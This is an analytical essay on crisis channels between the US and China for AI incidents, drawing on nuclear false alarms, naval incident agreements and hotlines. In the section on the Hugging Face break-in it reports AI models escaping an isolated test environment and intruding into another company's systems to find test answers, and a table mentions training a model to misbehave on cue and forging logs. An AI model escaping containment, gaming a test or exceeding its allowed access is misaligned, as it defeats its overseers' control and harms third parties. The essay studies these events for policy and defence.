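Forgers can also impersonate a government. In another of the article's scenarios, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's commanders planning a first strike, then slips it into a third country's intelligence systems. Even crude fakes can provoke a response. In 2016, a false news report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons led Pakistan's defence minister to remind Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too.

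Someone might exploit the new AI channel by phoning a duty officer in a minister's cloned voice. The simplest defence is a rule that a call never counts as an official message. The officer would hang up, call back on a number the two governments had exchanged in person, and ask for written confirmation over the official link.

A digital signature can protect the written message. The sender's computer uses a secret key to attach a code that depends on every character of the text. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text. The two governments would need to exchange public keys face to face, keep the secret keys off ordinary networks and agree on how to replace a stolen key. They could also require two officials to sign, so that a single thief or disloyal employee couldn't send a false alarm.

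These measures would have settled Feklisov's doubts about Scali, but they wouldn't have helped Kennedy with Gromyko or Carter with Brezhnev. Authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not whether the sender is telling the truth.

### What evidence costs the sender

To check the content, the receiver needs something that an honest government can provide more easily than a guilty one. The table lists some options for a government that claims its company's model broke into a foreign network by accident.

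| What the sender offers | Why an attacker would hesitate | What it costs an honest sender | How a liar might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public admission | Its leaders would suffer if the truth came out | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits | By controlling its own press |
| Logs of what the model did | They have to match the victim's records | A rival sees the model's skills and the testers' methods | By preparing false logs before the attack |
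| A supervised rerun of the test | The model might not repeat the escape | A rival gets a close look at the model | By training the model to misbehave on cue |
| Suspending the model | It loses a useful weapon | Lost income and research | By keeping a secret copy of the weights |
| A list of every machine the model entered, and how | It gives up its access | It may reveal flaws that its own spies use | By leaving one entry off the list |

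In Fearon's terms, a public admission is a hand-tying signal and suspending the model is a sunk-cost signal. Suspension is a weaker signal than it looks because weights are easy to copy. Sharing the list of compromised machines may offer the most value relative to what the sender gives up. It helps the victim immediately, and an attacker who wanted to keep spying would defeat the purpose of the operation by sharing it.

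Logs are more convincing if the company can't rewrite them after an incident. The company could compute a fingerprint of each day's logs and deposit it with a neutral body, which would learn nothing about the logs' contents. Investigators could later check whether the logs still matched the fingerprint. This wouldn't expose logs that were false from the start, so investigators would also need to compare them with the victim's own records.

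Good logs could make a large difference. Suppose an innocent sender would produce logs that pass inspection 80% of the time, and a guilty one only 10%. The government whose suspicion was 22% after the bare message would then lower it to about 3% if such logs arrived, and raise it to about 56% if they didn't.

An honest government might well withhold the logs because they would reveal the same secrets as a joint test, but withholding them would make it look guilty. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on a short list of records to share after any incident, such as the time of each connection and the commands the model sent to the victim's machines. The victim's network would already have received those commands, so sharing them would reveal little. The government could keep the model's reasoning and the testers' instructions secret.

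## How false alarms and misattributed incidents can escalate

A government can send a false warning in good faith, because its experts may mistake a fault for an attack or blame the wrong country. This becomes dangerous if officials act on the warning before anyone notices the mistake.

### From an alert to a response

Suppose monitoring software at a Chinese power company flags an intruder that behaves like an AI model. Analysts then have to work out whose model it is and whether anyone sent it on purpose, which is called attribution. They warn senior officials, who interpret the event in light of the rival's other recent actions and decide how to respond. A crisis channel can help or harm at each step, from detection to response.

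| Step | What can go wrong | How a channel can help | How a channel can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software flags harmless activity | The other government can report an intrusion the victim has missed | It can pass on its own false alarms too |
| Attribution | The traces point to the wrong country, or to nobody | The victim can ask whether the model belongs to a company in the other country | A hasty denial may turn out to be wrong |
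| Warning | The message gets stuck on the way | A duty officer can take it at any hour | Officials may hold back a warning while they wait for a reply |
| Interpretation | In a tense week, an accident looks like an attack | The sender can explain what happened | An unexpected call may itself seem ominous |
| Decision | Leaders act before they have the facts | A promise to investigate gives them a reason to wait | They may wait too long if the attack is real |

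Doubts about who caused an incident tend to disappear as reports move up to decision-makers. For example, an analyst might write that an intruder is "possibly American", and a summary for the minister might shorten this to "American". The minister then wouldn't know how weak the evidence was.

If AI tampered with the network that controls a country's nuclear weapons, or started a military cyberattack, leaders in Washington or Beijing might also have only minutes to judge whether the other government was behind it (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

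The other side can then detect this response. If China cut its military networks off from the internet and put its cyber units on alert, American analysts who didn't know about the intruder would see what looked like preparations for a fight.

### Why most alarms are false

The base rate of an event is how common it is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. When real attacks are rare, even very accurate detection software produces mostly false alarms.

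Suppose one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real attack, and the software flags 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are real, or about 9%.

The same alert is more likely to be real when attacks are more common. If one event in 100 were an attack, as might happen in a serious crisis, half of the alerts would be real. If one in 10,000 were, only about 1% would be real. Officials are therefore right to take an alert more seriously when relations are bad. But they can easily overestimate how much more likely an attack has become, and a crisis also brings more harmless but unusual activity, such as nervous engineers scanning their own networks.

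A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If another team with different tools and the same accuracy examined all 1,098 alerts, it would confirm 98 of the real ones and about 10 of the false ones. An alert that passed both checks would be real 91% of the time. If the second team used the same software on the same records, it would mostly repeat the original mistakes, so its agreement would add very little evidence that an alert was real.

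Error rates in a crisis are also hard to estimate because there have been so few crises to learn from. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that AI trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one. Software that wrongly flags 1% of harmless events in peacetime might flag far more once both sides' armed forces start behaving unusually.

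### The rocket Norway had announced

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a large rocket that resembled a submarine-launched nuclear missile, rising from an area where American submarines might operate. An attack could plausibly begin with a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars before a larger strike.

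The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radar crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to responding.

Norway had given Russia accurate notice of the launch in good time, and nobody in Moscow had any reason to doubt it. But after officials received the notice, it got lost somewhere inside the Russian government and never reached the radar crews.

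A message can easily get lost this way. If it passes through four offices, and each forwards it correctly 95% of the time, it will reach the intended recipient about 81% of the time. A hotline between leaders would not have helped, because the leaders weren't the people who needed the message. An AI notification would face the same problem. The US-China talks on AI have gone through officials who handle trade, while the first people to see an intrusion would probably be network engineers at a company or a military base.

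*AI In The Line Of Fire* lists the rocket alongside a 1979 false alarm at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, and a Soviet misidentification in 1983. It treats all three as evidence that human judgment is irreplaceable. That seems right but incomplete, because the people in Moscow also had a few minutes to watch the rocket's path. Better judgment wouldn't have helped much if they had needed to decide before the path was clear.

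### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

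American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and military planes were in the air, according to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that a special operations command analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation.

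CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war." US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying. A boarding might have led to an angry protest rather than a war, but it would still have been an armed operation against a nuclear power's ship based on a chatbot's mistake.

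The report's readers should have been more cautious, because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 did, and the chatbot were as accurate as the software in the earlier example, only about 1% of the ships it flagged would be carrying them. But the country was at war with Iran, whose nuclear programme had long worried American officials, so the report may have fitted what its readers already expected.

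Wide circulation may also have made the report look better supported than it was. However many officers repeated it, its only source was one chatbot's guess. The officials who caught the error checked how the analyst had produced the report, which was a much better test than asking who else believed it.

A call to Beijing might have helped if China had responded with shipping papers or an offer to let a third country inspect the cargo. A denial alone would have carried little weight, and the call would have given the crew, if guilty, time to get rid of the evidence. The channel for AI incidents, which the two governments agreed to set up months later, would have been an odd place to raise the matter, because the Americans thought until the last moment that they were dealing with smuggling.

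Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that people in the technology industry worry about rogue AI but neglect cases like this one, in which a chatbot nearly misled the United States under direct human supervision. Such cases may become more common. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy that aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. An analyst who receives a report from another agency may therefore not know how much of it came from a chatbot, or how well anyone tested that chatbot.

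### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had reported it to law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible.

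On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were responsible. The incident happened during an internal test of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and put them in an isolated environment. The models escaped the environment, searched for the answers to the test, and found them on Hugging Face's systems.

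Hugging Face detected the intrusion quite well. It used AI to separate real warning signs from the daily noise, and several signs together revealed the break-in. Relying on several signs together is the same principle as the second check in the earlier example. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

Attribution was much slower. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder had done, but it needed OpenAI to identify the intruder. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the intrusion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says its security team had noticed the unusual activity, but its announcement gives no date.

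Even identifying the model might not have shown who was responsible. Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model with public weights that anyone could download. If investigators had found a Chinese model with public weights, they would have learned almost nothing about whether the Chinese government was involved.

The incident did involve a Chinese model, but the victim, Hugging Face, was using it to analyse the attack records. American commercial models had refused to do this because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes this as a warning against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin.

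### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

Suppose the same models had broken into a similar company in China. Chinese investigators would have found a skilled and persistent intruder. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the *Journal* that in the real break-in the intruder browsed cybersecurity data and wasn't looking for anything a human attacker could sell. Investigators often take a lack of interest in money as a sign that a government is behind an attack, a reasonable inference that would have been wrong in this case.

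Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research group EleutherAI, told the *Washington Post* that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the break-in "an act of cyberwarfare". In NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, the writer Robert Wright builds on her remark with a scenario in which a criminal or terrorist group uses an AI model to take down part of the American power grid. Influential commentators blame China on circumstantial evidence, the president orders a matching attack on Chinese power grids, China retaliates, and the two countries end up exchanging missiles. Wright doesn't expect this within the next year or two, but thinks the risk is high enough to justify a serious effort to reduce it.

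Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* disagreed with two steps in the scenario. He thought the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack. Even if it did, he argued, past evidence suggests that retaliation is usually limited and doesn't spiral. Wright replied that this assumes a president who has capable intelligence staff and listens to them.

The 2026 cases partly support each of them. Hugging Face didn't accuse anyone while it lacked evidence, but a company has no armed forces and is under much less pressure to respond than a president facing a blackout. In the ship case, officials checked their intelligence, as Joshi would expect, but only after planes had taken off. Joshi's evidence about limited retaliation also comes from a period when people directed nearly all serious cyberattacks. If a model kept attacking while the two governments argued, each new intrusion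 could look like a reply to the last.

A channel could have shortened those ten days. A question from Beijing might have worked better than a warning from Washington, which probably would not have helped because the American government could only have passed on what OpenAI had told it. Chinese officials could have sent the times and a description of the intrusion and asked whether any American company was running a test that matched. Several companies could then have searched their records at once. They would still have needed to answer quickly and honestly, and that would have depended on American rules for reporting incidents.

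An American official whose first answer, on 12 July, was that no American company was involved might have believed it. Nine days later that answer would have looked like a lie, and Beijing would have had less reason to believe the true explanation. "We don't know yet, and we are checking" would have been less satisfying, but later findings could not have contradicted it in the same way.

Even an honest explanation is likely to change during an investigation. A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. If a government had sent a similar pair of messages to a rival, the rival might have suspected that the sender had hidden the extra accounts until it feared discovery. It would help if the sender stated in the first message that its list of accounts was incomplete and when to expect an update.

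### LaRoche's missing criteria

EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. He worries that without shared criteria for reporting incidents and responding to them, a technical event could look like an attack.

Silence on a crisis channel could be mistaken for guilt if the two governments disagree about which incidents to report. Suppose American officials think an incident is worth reporting only if it causes damage, while Chinese officials think any entry into a government network counts. An American AI model enters a Chinese ministry's network and damages nothing. American officials learn of it and don't call. Chinese officials find the intrusion, assume that an innocent government would have told them, and conclude that it was espionage. Both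 governments have followed their own rules, and the channel has made things slightly worse, because without it Chinese officials wouldn't have expected a call.

The sender can also misread the receiver's response. If Washington did call, Chinese officials might shut down some networks and search others for similar intruders. These are sensible precautions, but they could look like preparations for a cyberattack. The two sides could agree in advance that some steps are normal after a notice, and that the receiver will say which ones it is taking.

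LaRoche's argument is persuasive for incidents that someone has recognised, but criteria couldn't have sped up OpenAI's discovery or revealed to American officers that a chatbot was behind the ship report. Detailed criteria are also risky because a government that knew exactly what its rival considered reportable could keep its own operations just below that level. The criteria could perhaps be firm about a few grave cases, such as entry into a nuclear command network, and leave the rest to judgment.

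In The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, American and Chinese security experts propose related rules, including red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The red lines should make intrusions into nuclear systems rarer, but an accidental intrusion would look worse because the victim would see it as a broken promise. The hotline is therefore more important if governments adopt the other two rules.

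### When a channel adds alarms

A channel might also bring officials more warnings than they can handle. With 100,000 suspicious events a year, the software in the earlier example produces about three alerts a day. If each government forwarded all of its alerts, the other would receive three more a day, and 10 of every 11 would be false. Duty officers would soon stop taking them seriously. If the governments forwarded only alerts that had passed an independent second check, each would receive about two a week, and most would be real.

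Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could overload decision-makers with information during a crisis, amplify their psychological blind spots and speed up escalation. A channel that automatically passed on AI-generated warnings would worsen that overload.

Whether a message raises a new alarm depends largely on what the receiver already knows. If Chinese engineers have found an intruder, an American explanation can't alert them to anything new, though it could mislead them. If they haven't noticed anything, the message creates an alarm.

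Suppose one country's AI models cause 20 intrusions a year that the other country notices. The victim mistakes one in ten for a deliberate attack if it gets no explanation, but only one in 25 if the first country explains them through a crisis channel. The channel then prevents 1.2 mistakes a year. Suppose the first country also sends warnings about incidents the other would never have noticed, and one in 100 of these warnings sets off a false scare. Fifty such warnings a year would cause half a scare, so the channel would still be worth having. At 120 warnings a year, the false scares would cancel out the benefit.

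These figures are made up, and they leave out the real dangers that some of the extra warnings would help the receiver stop. Still, they suggest that governments should explain visible incidents quickly, even when they know little, and check more carefully before reporting something the other side hasn't seen. The exception is an incident the other side will probably discover later, because the earlier silence would then look like concealment.

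False alarms also happen without a crisis channel. The rocket and the ship report both caused a scare without any message from a rival. According to Lawfare, American defence officials learned in the autumn of 2020 that the Chinese armed forces genuinely feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly used the military telephone link between the two countries to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Milley could say something useful because the Americans already knew what the Chinese were afraid of. It's hard to tell how much the call achieved, because most crisis communications are secret and nobody can find out what would have happened without them.

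The same link has failed at other tense moments. According to War on the Rocks, Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China refused Austin's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered American airspace, although the Americans had understood that the link was for this kind of event.

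An unanswered call can add to the alarm, because the caller has to guess whether the other side is angry, unprepared or hiding something. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for the United States and China to make a habit of talking before they need to. Regular test calls would be a modest start. Duty officers who spoke every week would know how long a reply normally takes, and they could check before a crisis whether a message reaches the engineers.

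## Whether military agreements reduced dangerous incidents

In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, and they began talking regularly afterward. Supporters of confidence-building measures often cite this pact, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, as proof that rivals can make accidents rarer. The agreement probably helped, but the best-known figures are weak evidence that it did. The United States and China have tried similar measures with less success.

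### Rules for ships at close quarters

In the 1960s the Soviet Union expanded its navy, and its ships began to follow American ones around the world. Soviet spy ships, built like fishing trawlers, cut across the bows of aircraft carriers and through groups of refuelling ships. Some American captains also manoeuvred aggressively. *Russian Spy Ship Off Delaware Brings Back Cold War Memories* (Winkler, 2017) describes how the captain of the 90,000-ton carrier *Enterprise* headed straight for a trawler at top speed until it got out of the way. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes by an American carrier, killing the whole crew.

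The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staff worked out the agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, lists its rules. A ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards each other or shine lights at each other's bridges, and they must use agreed signals when in sight of each other. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must give advance notice of actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended protection to civilian ships.

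The agreement sets no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted them, but the Americans preferred general standards of conduct, as Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The Americans also insisted on leaving out rules for submarines that follow other submarines.

### Why the navies kept meeting

Each navy sent its complaints through the naval attachés at the embassies, and delegations met once a year to review them. The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets". The two navies also discussed only encounters that both had witnessed, so they had little reason to worry about leakage.

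The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching a Soviet exercise, and counted eight incidents in about two weeks. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser argued that the Soviet side could call this a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went, but declined the more lavish entertainment. Winkler (2022) reports in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

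Both navies changed their behaviour after complaints. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said several kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner later that year, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The interference stopped after the United States protested under the agreement. An American admiral found the Soviet delegation very conciliatory at the next review.

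The Soviet Navy had its own reason to protect the agreement. One American delegate thought the Soviet Navy valued its direct relationship with the US Navy because no other Soviet service had one. A crisis channel for AI might last longer if the officials who ran it also gained some standing from it.

### From a hundred incidents to forty

The most quoted evidence that the agreement worked is that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo credits the figure to a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. It's unclear who counted the incidents or what they counted as an incident.

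A 1972 study found far fewer incidents, 79 over six years or about 13 a year, and spy ships were involved in 32 of them. Winkler thinks the true number was much higher, because many reports never reached senior commanders. The figure of 100 may also include minor encounters that the 1972 study missed. Anyone who compared that study's 13 with McVadon's 40 would conclude that incidents had tripled. A before-and-after comparison is useful only if both counts cover the same kind of event.

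The agreement may also have changed how many incidents captains reported. They may have filed more complaints because they knew an admiral would take them up at the next review, or fewer because they settled small disputes by signal.

Winkler's book on the subject still concludes that incidents became much rarer and less severe. McKinney (2019), reviewing the book, calls Winkler the leading scholar of the agreement but points out that the history is one-sided. Winkler interviewed or wrote to nearly every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources. The book therefore provides little evidence about whether Soviet captains thought American ships had become less dangerous.

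### Détente, Vietnam and the rules

The number of incidents might have fallen without any agreement. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leaders signed nearly a dozen agreements at the Moscow summit of May 1972, including limits on nuclear weapons. Relations were improving, so both governments already had reason to restrain their captains. The fleets may also have met less often. Moss, drawing on Winkler, names the Vietnam War as one reason American and Soviet ships had been so close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Governments also tend to negotiate this kind of agreement after a run of bad years, which often ends without any intervention.

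Incidents can fall because fleets meet less often, even if each encounter is as dangerous as before. For example, if 100 of 1,000 encounters a year led to incidents before the agreement and 40 of 400 did afterwards, the number of incidents would have fallen by 60%, but the rate would still be 10%. The usual figures don't include the number of encounters, so they can't rule this out.

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war is better evidence for the agreement. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. Fewer encounters between the two navies can't explain the lack of incidents. Pedrozo partly credits the agreement.

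Politics clearly mattered, because the harassment of 1980 and 1983 began when relations were at their worst. The agreement didn't prevent those episodes, but it seems to have helped each navy get the other to stop. Détente can't explain why the harassment near the airliner's wreckage stopped in 1983, when relations were still dreadful.

### The Black Sea collisions

The agreement applied only on the high seas. On 12 February 1988, the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross such waters peacefully. Soviet warships rammed both. In messages quoted by Aceves, the *Yorktown* reported minor hull damage and two unusable missiles, and the *Caron* reported no damage. The *Caron*'s crew called the collision an "IncSea violation", although the agreement's rules were unclear in those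 waters.

The yearly review was still useful. That summer a Soviet admiral complained that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right there. McKinney suggests a similar bargain with China over American voyages in the South China Sea.

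The agreement has worked less well in recent years, and its survival seems to be poor evidence that pilots follow it. In April 2016 Russian attack planes repeatedly flew past the American destroyer *Donald Cook*, once at an estimated 30 feet. Two months later the two countries reaffirmed the agreement, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports. In February 2017 another Russian jet came within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots. The yearly reviews continued, with one in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* argues that encounters still got worse and that the two countries need to reassess the agreement.

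### The United States and China start with consultations

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings about safety at sea, but the two sides didn't adopt a set of rules like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days.

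The two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September, but they disagreed about the surveillance itself as well as the flying. The United States considers military surveillance lawful in the zone beyond a country's territorial waters where that country controls fishing and mining, while China regards such surveillance off its coast as a threat to its security. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in China's zone. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the cable it was towing and then stopped in its path.

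Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who worked at the Pentagon during the 1998 negotiations, argues that Soviet-style rules wouldn't have helped. Those rules bound only the two armed forces, but Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it covered only military systems, because private companies develop the leading models.

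Pedrozo also objects that such an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige. That may be true, but prestige seems to have kept the Soviet Navy committed to its own agreement.

The two armed forces adopted rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and for encounters between aircraft in 2015. Townshend and Medcalf found in *Shifting waters* that Chinese naval and coastguard crews were taking fewer tactical risks than a few years earlier, and that Beijing now favoured confidence-building measures it had previously refused to consider. A decision in Beijing to avoid accidents could explain both changes, in which case the rules would be more a sign of the new caution than its cause.

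### More than 180 intercepts

In October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft since late 2021. This was more than in the previous decade, so the yearly rate had risen roughly fivefold or more. The rules for encounters were in force throughout but evidently didn't prevent the rise.

The number is imprecise. American officials did not call most of these flights "unsafe", a term they keep for the worst cases, according to a news report carried by Tegna. The Pentagon published details of only 15, according to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*. The total came without the number of American flights, so it can't show whether each flight had become more dangerous. A total of intercepts also leaves out China's complaint, which is about the American flights themselves.

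China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The timing of the suspension and the incidents doesn't correspond closely enough to test whether talks reduce incidents.

| Period | Military talks | Chinese intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 to August 2022 | Available | Part of the total of more than 180 |
| August 2022 to October 2023 | Several suspended | The rest of the total, then a very close pass on 24 October |
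| November 2023 to April 2024 | Leaders agree to resume them in November; senior officers speak in December; maritime talks resume in April | American officials report less unsafe behaviour |

The published total isn't split at August 2022, so it doesn't show whether intercepts became more common after the talks stopped. The improvement in 2023 began before the talks resumed. On 24 October, a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber, and CNN's *China's unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* quotes officials as saying there had been no major incident since then. The countries' top officers didn't speak until December (The Diplomat, 2024), and the maritime talks resumed only in April 2024, after a break of nearly two years (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume*, 2024). American officials were still describing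 the decline at the time of the April talks, according to a report published by Joint Base San Antonio.

The flying became safer before the talks resumed, so the talks can't have started the improvement, though they may have helped to sustain it afterwards. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders wanted better relations around the time of the November summit, told pilots to be more careful and then reopened the talks.

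### The hotline in two Middle East wars

Hotlines are for incidents that the rules have failed to prevent. Washington and Moscow first used theirs in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate. Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were joining the war, so Johnson used the hotline to explain where they were going and why.

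Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day.

In October 1973, during the next Arab-Israeli war, Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was violating a ceasefire. A day later he threatened to act alone, in a letter delivered through the Soviet embassy, and the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert. The superpowers avoided a clash in both wars, but there is no way to know whether they would have done so without the hotline. It carried threats and protests as well as reassurance, much as it did in the 1979 exchange over Afghanistan. The *Liberty* message is the clearest example of the hotline being useful, because it addressed a specific misunderstanding before it arose.

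### Calls that China did not answer

China and the United States set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, American officials tried for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts by phone.

The U.S. and Chinese militaries agreed on their own crisis line in 2008. To use it, one capital must first request a call or video conference over an encrypted connection, and the agreement gives the other at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. The two sides may talk sooner if they wish.

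When Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable* in March 2009, the Americans called. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy. Officials from the two sides spoke about 24 hours later. This was well within the 48-hour deadline the two sides had agreed to a year earlier, though it felt like a failure to the Americans. That deadline would be even less suitable for AI incidents. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were active for only about four days, so a reply after 48 hours would have come about halfway through the attack.

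David Sedney, who negotiated the line for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Test calls can therefore prove that the equipment works and someone is on duty, but not that this person has permission to say anything in a crisis.

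China deliberately refused to take the American call after the balloon shootdown in February 2023. Its defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, accused China of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure. A less calculating explanation is that Chinese political leaders decide slowly and together, and don't let generals improvise with a foreign counterpart. Either way, the problem was political, so faster equipment wouldn't have solved it.

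### Do safety nets encourage risks?

According to Fortune, Chinese leaders also suspect that hotlines help the United States get away with provocations. If American commanders know they can explain an accident over the phone, they may send more planes close to the Chinese coast. Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts, for instance, may drive faster and lose some of the safety the belts provide.

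The argument is valid, but it requires a fairly large change in behaviour. Suppose the United States makes 100 close flights a year, each with a 1% chance of a collision, and each collision has a 10% chance of leading to an armed clash. The expected number of clashes is 0.1 a year. A hotline that halves the chance of a collision leading to a clash would reduce this to 0.05. The United States would have to double its flights, or double the chance of a collision on each one, to cancel out the benefit. A smaller increase would still cause more collisions, and probably more deaths, even though the risk of a clash would be lower.

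The record only weakly supports the argument. According to a CNN report that Pedrozo cites, American surveillance flights off China resumed in May 2001, weeks after the fatal collision and seven years before the military line existed, so the flights didn't depend on the line. The United States began a more aggressive programme of voyages through disputed waters in 1979, seven years after its agreement with the Soviet Union, and the Black Sea collisions arose from that programme. But its purpose was to challenge legal claims, and it's hard to see why the agreement would have been necessary for that.

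The Soviet reviews made the United States more cautious at least twice, when American pilots changed how they approached bombers and when Mustin recommended backing off in the Black Sea. A hotline does less to encourage such caution because it is used only after something has gone wrong. China's objection is therefore stronger against a hotline alone than against one combined with regular reviews, where China could complain about the flights themselves.

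In theory, China could discourage the flights by leaving the phone unanswered, which would make them more dangerous. If that was China's aim, it didn't work, because the United States kept flying. Not answering also put Chinese crews at risk, and the only person lost in the 2001 collision was Chinese.

### The promise of September 2026

At the September summit, the two governments promised to speed up their work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported. According to Xinhua, they also promised to sign their memorandum on these communications "as soon as possible".

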